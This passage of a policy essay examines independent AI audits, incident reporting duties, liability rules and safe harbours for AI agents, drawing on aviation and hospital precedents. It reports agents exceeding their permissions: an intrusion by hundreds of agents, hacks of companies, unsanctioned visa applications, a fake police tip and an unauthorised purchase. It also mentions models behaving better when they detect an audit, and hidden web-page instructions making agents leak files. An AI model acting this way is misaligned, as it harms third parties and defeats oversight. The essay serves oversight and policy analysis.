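The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) offers the proposal closest to the Gujarat system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to audits neutrally and fund their work with fees from companies. The Federation argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. This overlooks the public institutes but fairly describes the White House's plan.

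However, the fees would be opt-in, whereas Gujarat's factories had to be audited, so a developer with something to hide could stay out of the scheme. It would have reason to join if insurers, government buyers or a safe harbour accepted only audits assigned by the clearinghouse.

Results are also likely to be weaker with AI, partly because there is no legal limit or agreed test for an agent's tendency to deceive its users, so two honest auditors could test for it differently and disagree. Soot measurements have both, so a second reading can expose a false one.

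Rare failures make it even harder to check an auditor's work by repeating the tests. If an agent fails on average once in 1,000 runs, an honest auditor who runs it 1,000 times has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures. A re-check that finds one therefore does not show that the auditor did anything wrong. Inspectors would do better to examine the auditor's methods and records than to compare final results. A model might also recognise an audit and behave better during it.

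Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do the same job, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI models and few outsiders have the skill to test them. Many of those outsiders have worked for a developer or hope to, so an auditor may want to please a company that did not choose it. Random assignment would also give an unfamiliar auditor access to valuable secrets. A clearinghouse could let a developer reject an auditor for a stated conflict of interest or security problem, but frequent rejections would in effect let developers choose their own auditors again.

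Finally, a truthful report changes behaviour only if someone can act on it. The EU can fine a developer, but in the United States the accord provides no penalty, so an auditor's unfavourable report would matter mainly if courts, insurers or customers saw it.

Despite these differences, the main lesson probably still applies, because auditors depend on their clients regardless of what they measure. Without new legislation, the six companies could adopt part of the remedy by paying into a common fund and letting a neutral body pick their auditors.

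### Can public bodies keep up?

A government may be too slow to evaluate a technology that changes every few months. Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos to selected organisations in 2026, the US agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to it, according to IFP. The American centre also lost two directors in four months, which supports this objection.

Pay is part of the difficulty. IFP's proposal assumes an average salary of $195,200, or about $350,000 per person including other costs. It would pay senior researchers more than the usual government limit, but the best of them can still earn far more at an AI developer.

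IFP's budget may also be too low, because it assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs major changes. The short life of the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro suggests that tests need such changes sooner. If most tests last no longer than that, staff cannot move on to other work once they have built the first set.

Computing costs are another weak point. IFP sets aside 8 per cent of its staffing and overhead costs for computing, or about $5.7 million of the $84 million. By the estimate mentioned earlier, the cost of testing the most advanced models at least triples each year. At that rate, the same amount of testing would cost about $51 million after two years.

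These problems call for more money and flexible hiring, but they are not evidence that private evaluators would do better. A private company has little reason to pay for some tests, such as a search for hidden weaknesses in foreign models that government agencies might use. The UK institute shows that a well-funded public body can test leading models before release, although the unsanctioned actions in its July tests show that it too can lose track of what agents are doing.

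### Political and commercial pressure

A public evaluator may end up serving the government of the day or the industry it is meant to check. The reports about the American centre raise the first worry. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made all federal agencies less independent, so it wants outside auditors to do the testing. But the clearinghouse it proposes would also be a federal body, so an administration could pressure that instead.

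Firm rules offer some protection. An official who assigns auditors by lottery makes fewer decisions that others could influence than one who picks them. A law could also require the centre to publish every result by a fixed date. Under such a law, the sudden silence of 2026, which drew letters from Congress, would have been illegal.

Industry can exert pressure through gifts. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million worth of free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The conflict of interest is mild because the lab's job is to detect biological threats, not to judge those companies. It would be serious at an institute that tested their models. Such an institute may still depend on free access because testing is expensive, and only public money or a legal right of access would remove that dependence.

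### Tests that companies already fund

Developers already pay for many tests, and free public ones might drive out private suppliers. This is a real risk when a public test duplicates one that companies would have bought. If a government spends $10 million on a programming benchmark and developers cut their spending by $10 million in response, the public gains at most a more independent result.

Companies have good reason to measure what their customers pay for, such as programming skill. IFP would therefore assign few staff to general tests of ability, because it thinks industry already excels at them, but would still have the centre run and review some as an independent check. Companies have less reason to measure harm to strangers. Public money therefore adds most when it pays for tests of that harm, or for resources that all private evaluators can use, such as failure records and audit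 formats. A start-up that audits hospital agents, for example, would benefit from a public library of failure records without losing business to it.

### One test, one mistake

Errors in a public test can spread to everyone who relies on it. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems checking other AI systems will pass on shared blind spots, and the same argument applies to the public tests they recommend. If a national safety test does not check for instructions hidden in images, every developer that trains its agents to pass the test may overlook that risk, and so may every insurer that sets premiums by the score.

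Using more than one evaluator reduces the risk of missing a dangerous agent. Suppose two tests each miss 10 per cent of dangerous agents. If their blind spots are independent, only 1 per cent of dangerous agents will pass both. If the second test misses half of the agents that the first one missed, 5 per cent will pass both. The second test is therefore much more useful if a different team writes it from different evidence.

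Governments could fund several evaluators and let them share failure records but not test questions. Duplicating work costs money, but so would an undetected mistake if there were only one test. Evaluators should compete on their record of finding faults rather than for developers' approval. Under Gujarat's old system, factories chose among competing auditors, which rewarded auditors who reported what the factories wanted.

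### Failures that attackers could use

A public failure record can also teach criminals how to repeat the failure. Software security usually handles this problem with staged disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the responsible company privately, then publishes it after a fixed period, often 90 days. This gives the company time to fix the flaw, and the deadline keeps it from ignoring the problem indefinitely.

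An evaluator could do the same with agents. It would tell the developer about a flaw at once, then warn the model's deployers, and publish the details once a repair was available or the deadline had passed. IFP describes a US plan for a centre that would issue such warnings for critical infrastructure. Banks, utilities and similar companies would report attacks that used AI, and the centre would alert the others so they could fix the same weakness.

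The hard part is setting the disclosure deadline. By early November, only a small fraction of the software flaws in Anthropic's public ledger were listed as fixed. A strict 90-day rule could therefore make many flaws public while attackers could still use them, but an open-ended delay would remove the pressure to fix them. Copies of an open-weight model may never be fixed.

An evaluator that finds a way to attack an agent could publish a general warning early and give the details only to developers and accredited testers, who need them to check whether a repair works. For example, deployers need to know soon that text hidden in a web page can make an agent send out private files, so that they can remove the agent's access to those files. They can do this without knowing the exact wording that worked.

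## How liability affects the sharing of failure data

Liability gives companies a reason to want shared failure records, which also help insurers and courts. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of such records. A court can hardly apply Learned Hand's test without knowing how often a failure happens and how much a precaution helps. Haykel (2025) argues in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that if leading developers shared their safety methods, courts could judge reasonable care against concrete practices.

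Published records also make it harder for a company to claim it did not know about a risk. Once a public registry describes how hidden text made a purchasing agent send out a payroll file, a company that sells a similar agent can hardly call the same kind of attack unforeseeable.

A company that shares a record of a failure takes a legal risk. A candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

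### When a test creates evidence

Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of having a hidden flaw that would cause $10 million of harm. A $300,000 test would find the flaw, and repairing it would cost $3 million. The expected harm without the test is $2 million, while the test and the expected repair cost $900,000 in total, so the test is well worth buying.

| | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts consider only what the company knew | Negligence, if courts also penalise failure to test |
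|---|---|---|---|
| **Company's expected cost without the test** | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |
| **Company's expected cost with the test** | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| **Does it test?** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **What a record of the flaw helps a victim prove** | Causation | Causation and fault | Causation and fault |

If courts judge negligence only by what a company knew, the company is better off not looking for flaws. Once it finds one, it must either pay for an expensive repair or face almost certain liability, whereas nobody can use a flaw it never found to prove that it was careless. Shavell (1992) found that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about risks, and that negligence does so only if courts ask what a company should have found out.

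American courts sometimes consider what a manufacturer should have known about its product. In a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. The developer of an AI agent could face the same argument, but the victim would have to show that a suitable test existed and would have found the flaw. This is easier to show for a well-known attack, such as hidden instructions, than for a kind of failure nobody has described. A public library of failures would therefore make it harder for a company to avoid liability by remaining ignorant of them.

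Strict liability removes the incentive not to test only if victims can collect. Let q be the chance of a flaw, H the harm it would cause, r the cost of repair, t the cost of the test and ℓ the share of harm the company expects to pay for. The company gains from testing if

t < q(ℓH − r)

In the example, ℓ has to exceed 45 per cent. If victims can trace only a third of the harm to the agent, a strictly liable company will skip the test too. Under either rule, a record can also hurt a company that finds a flaw and ignores it, because knowingly ignoring a serious risk can justify punitive damages.

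Companies, like cyber insurers, use lawyers to limit what an investigation reveals. Legal privilege can keep confidential legal advice and some documents prepared for a lawsuit from the other side, but this protection is uncertain. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. The researchers Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in cybersecurity and found that some lawyers told investigators not to write a report.

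### The cost of publishing

Strict liability does less to encourage companies to publish test results than to test their agents. Suppose a company repairs a flaw that has already caused $5 million of harm. If it says nothing, victims will trace a fifth of the harm to the agent and collect $1 million. If it publishes the details, they will trace four-fifths and collect $4 million. Society would gain from publication, which would also help other companies prevent $8 million of harm, but the company says nothing because publishing would cost it an extra $3 million.

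The company's $3 million would go to people with valid claims, so it is not a loss to society. A law that kept the record from being used in court would get the warning published at those victims' expense. A law that required publication would serve both the victims and the people the warning would protect, but it would give the company more reason to avoid looking for flaws and to describe any it found as vaguely as possible. Aviation and medicine have each partly solved this problem.

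### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, agreed to collect the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and also takes reports from air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database.

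Reporters get two kinds of protection. Under federal regulations, the FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, to take enforcement action. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence as long as

- she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it
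- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.

The programme does not cover accidents or crimes, so the FAA can use reports of them. The FAA's promise binds only the FAA, so an injured passenger can still sue, although she will learn little from the anonymous database about who was at fault.

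NASA has received more than two million voluntary aviation safety reports and now receives about 100,000 a year. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, credits much of aviation's safety record to the study of past accidents and incidents. That is plausible, but nobody can separate the effect of NASA's reports from that of better aircraft, training and navigation equipment over the same half-century. NASA warns that voluntary reports do not show how common a problem is. Similar reports about AI agents would help developers learn how agents fail, but insurers would still need data on how often they fail.

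The FAA gives up little by offering this protection, since it waives only a penalty that it would have imposed itself. An AI company mainly fears damages, which are owed to the victims. A system closer to aviation's would protect engineers from dismissal or fines when they report their own mistakes or near misses, but would not change the company's liability.

### Confidential analysis in hospitals

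The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 goes further by keeping some evidence out of lawsuits. American hospitals and doctors can send reports and analyses of errors to federally listed patient safety organisations. This "patient safety work product" is generally exempt from subpoena and discovery, and courts may not admit it as evidence in civil, criminal or administrative proceedings. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it in breach of the Act can face a civil fine.

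The Act protects the analysis but not the underlying facts. Medical records, bills and other original records stay available to the patient, as does any information the hospital collects separately from its safety reporting. Protected information can be disclosed in a criminal case if a judge first reviews it in private and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, is material to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. A hospital can also disclose protected information if every provider identified in it agrees.

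The boundary between protected and unprotected records has caused years of litigation. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a hospital's reports of harmful incidents were not protected if state law required the hospital to keep them, even though the hospital had also placed them in its safety reporting system. An AI law would have to settle the same question, because a developer might otherwise send every internal document to a safety organisation and claim that all of them were confidential.

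There is little evidence that the Act reduced harm. Nobody knows the total number of reports, because most remain with the private organisations that receive them. The federal government's shared database published its first results in 2019, 14 years after the Act. That year the US health department's inspector general found that 59 per cent of general hospitals in the Medicare programme worked with a patient safety organisation. Nearly all of those hospitals considered the work valuable, but they were judging a service they had chosen to use.

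The inspector general also estimated that 27 per cent of Medicare patients in hospital suffered some harm from their care in October 2008, and 25 per cent in October 2018. This rough comparison gives no sign of a large improvement, though it does not separate hospitals that used the new system from those that did not. Protection may not solve the biggest problem either. In the 2008 sample, hospitals' own incident systems captured only about 14 per cent of harmful events, mainly because staff did not think they had to report such events.

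Companies may also overestimate the legal cost of disclosing failures. From 2001 the University of Michigan's health system told patients about medical errors and offered compensation when it was at fault. New claims per patient visit fell by about 36 per cent compared with earlier years, and lawsuits fell by about 65 per cent. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of that time, so the decline cannot all be attributed to the programme, but disclosure evidently did not cause a surge in lawsuits.

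### What AI companies have to report

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report agents that break out of their controls. Existing reporting duties come mainly from states and the EU.

| Rule | Deadline for a report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
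| **New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315** | 72 hours | Take effect at the start of 2027 |
| **EU AI Act** | Without undue delay | In force for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| **White House demand** | Immediately | Made on 9 October 2026, with no stated penalty |

Laws define reportable incidents narrowly. California officials said that the July intrusion did not meet the state's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen its law. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition as California. OpenAI did report the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient. But it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it, because only non-binding guidance says that a "serious incident" includes a cybersecurity breach.

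Without clear duties to report failures, companies choose when to disclose them. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and it sent the message to a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google disclosed this almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

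The White House made the demand after Anthropic reported that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement by the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. The task force called notification and repair "not optional" and told companies to cooperate with law enforcement and prevent a recurrence.

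The statement included no penalty for hiding incidents or protection for companies that report them. A company that reports an incident must therefore pay for repairs and may supply evidence against itself, while one that hides an incident mainly risks angering the government. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. The task force put defence undersecretary Emil Michael in charge of building a reporting system and has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI.

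The effect of a reporting deadline also depends on when it starts to run. The fake police tip from an Anthropic model dates from July, but Anthropic discovered it in late September and told the Philadelphia police in early October. A 72-hour limit that runs from discovery would have shortened only the time between discovery and notification. Such a limit may even give companies a reason to review fewer of their agents' logs, because the deadline never starts for incidents they don't find. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor, so that companies can't avoid the deadline by not looking.

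NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends such monitoring, along with keeping evidence and notifying the government, but all ten of its practices are voluntary. It says companies should look for "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits, whether or not an outsider is harmed. They should also look for near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The July intrusion would count, but the attack on the café would not, because the definition excludes actions that an attacker directed. A registry built only on this definition would therefore omit attacks of this kind, which are one of the best-known ways agents cause harm.

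Any reporting duty also needs a severity threshold. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) reported that AI companies were looking into "tens of thousands" of security incidents by late September. Officials who received a separate report on each would struggle to find the serious ones.

The disclosures of 2026 are some evidence against the theory that fear of lawsuits keeps companies silent. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed accounts without legal protection, and OpenAI let the evaluator METR investigate the July intrusion. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, METR reported that about 700 agents had carried out the attack and more than 1,200 had used an unsanctioned message board. But these cases were unusual because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and both companies were under intense public scrutiny. A small deployer whose agent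 quietly corrupts a customer's database faces neither of these pressures to disclose.

### A protected channel for agents

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments try out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. It also recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of serious cases. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

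The effect of a rule protecting incident reports depends heavily on its wording. If an agent destroys a hospital's records and the agent's developer reports this the next day, the hospital can still sue under a rule that only bars using the report as evidence, but a rule barring lawsuits over any reported incident would leave it with no claim. The second rule would also reward the developer for filing quickly rather than for preventing the loss.

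Experience in medicine suggests protecting the company's analysis of a failure but not the underlying facts. The hospital could still obtain the agent's logs and permissions and find out when the company learned of the failure. The engineers' explanation of why the safeguards failed, and their list of other products with the same weakness, would go to a safety body and be inadmissible in court. This would reduce the company's fear of supplying evidence of its own fault while preserving most of the evidence of causation.

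The hospital might still lose a case that it would have won with the protected analysis. Aviation limits this problem by excluding accidents from protection. A law on AI agents could likewise fully protect reports of near misses, where nobody has a claim, and give only limited protection once an agent has harmed someone. Independent investigators could then publish the facts of serious incidents for victims to use.

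A law can require companies to report failures while protecting the reports. A 2022 US law on cyber attacks against critical infrastructure makes reporting compulsory but keeps the reports, and documents created solely to prepare them, out of evidence. The company's other records remain open to discovery. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour combining compulsory and voluntary channels for AI. Compulsory reports, together with figures on how much work agents do, could let insurers calculate failure rates, while protected voluntary reports could give engineers candid explanations.

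Developers can also share information about failures among themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, though it is unclear how companies use it. Such an agreement is a club good, so courts and small deployers get nothing from it.

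### Three proposed safe harbours

Other proposals protect a company for passing a test or publishing information, rather than for reporting an incident.

| | What the company must do | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| **AI AGENT Act (S. 5051)** | Obtain certification from a recognised body | A rebuttable presumption that it complies with the bill's duties |
| **California's SB 813** | Pass audits by a private body that the state's attorney general has approved | A defence in California lawsuits over personal injury or property damage |
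| **RISE Act (S. 2081)** | Publish and update details of its system, including known failures, and avoid reckless or fraudulent conduct | Immunity for its system's errors when licensed professionals use it |

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in 2025. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027. California's SB 813 does not seem to have become law, and its legislative session has ended.

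The AI AGENT Act offers the weakest protection. Its duties include protecting users' data, avoiding foreseeable harm, keeping auditable records and acting with ordinary care. A certified company would be presumed to have met these duties, but the other side could present evidence that it had not. The presumption covers only compliance with the bill and is not a general defence to lawsuits. A judge in a negligence case might still treat certification as evidence of care.

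SB 813 would have directly affected lawsuits, but only those over injury or property damage. It would have made no difference to the café's staff, whose losses were financial.

The RISE Act comes closest to rewarding the disclosure of failure data, since developers keep their immunity only if they disclose how their systems fail. The professional who uses the system becomes responsible for its errors. That makes sense when a doctor has read a published warning that a diagnostic system misses a certain tumour and can order another scan, but much less sense when the doctor cannot detect the error, because the developer could prevent it more cheaply. The Act would also give developers less reason to fix failures they had already disclosed.

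### Certainty, and the weak test as a shield

The best argument for a safe harbour is that companies respond badly to vague legal standards, as in the earlier example of the $4 million precaution. A law could name the precaution, protect companies that took it and treat those that didn't as negligent. A start-up could also show investors and insurers a certificate more easily than a legal opinion about what a jury might think in five years.

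All three proposals reward companies that join, but a company that stays out only faces existing law. Haykel warns that reckless or poorly funded developers may be the ones that stay out.

Companies that do join may let a weak test replace their own judgement. Suppose certification removes 60 per cent of an agent's $2 million expected harm, leaving $800,000, and a further check costing $200,000 would prevent half of the remainder. A fully liable company would buy the check because it would save $400,000 in expected liability, but a company with complete immunity would save nothing and would not buy it. If the certificate created only a presumption, the company would buy the check if it expected victims to overcome the presumption in more than half of cases.

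Complete immunity would also remove strict liability's limit on how many agents the company runs.

Haykel raises further objections to SB 813. The private certifiers would need developers as customers, so they might compete by being lenient, though assigning auditors independently could reduce this problem. New capabilities could make an audit obsolete within weeks or months. The attorney general could withdraw a certifier's approval but might lack the expertise to know when its methods were outdated. Haykel also doubts that the science is ready. In 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, despite a safeguard meant to prevent such purchases.

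Several conditions would address much of this. A certificate should protect a company from liability only for harms that the test covers, so passing a test for hidden instructions would be no defence when an agent deletes a hospital's records. The certificate should expire when the developer changes the model substantially or learns of a serious new failure. A company that hides a failure should lose its protection for that failure retroactively.

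The protection should also not excuse the company from paying compensation. A safe harbour could rule out punitive damages and remove any presumption of fault, but still let victims who prove their case recover their losses. Under strict liability, the certified company in the example would still face the remaining $800,000 and would buy the extra check. It would have less certainty than under complete immunity, but it could insure against a loss of that size.

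Mandatory incident reports could help make up for the attorney general's lack of expertise. If one certifier's agents caused twice as many incidents per million tasks as comparable agents from another, an official could investigate without first understanding either certifier's methods. This would work for common failures, but reports of rare catastrophes would reveal a bad test only after the harm was done. Immunity for those harms would therefore depend on trust in the certifier, and the case for granting it is weakest there.
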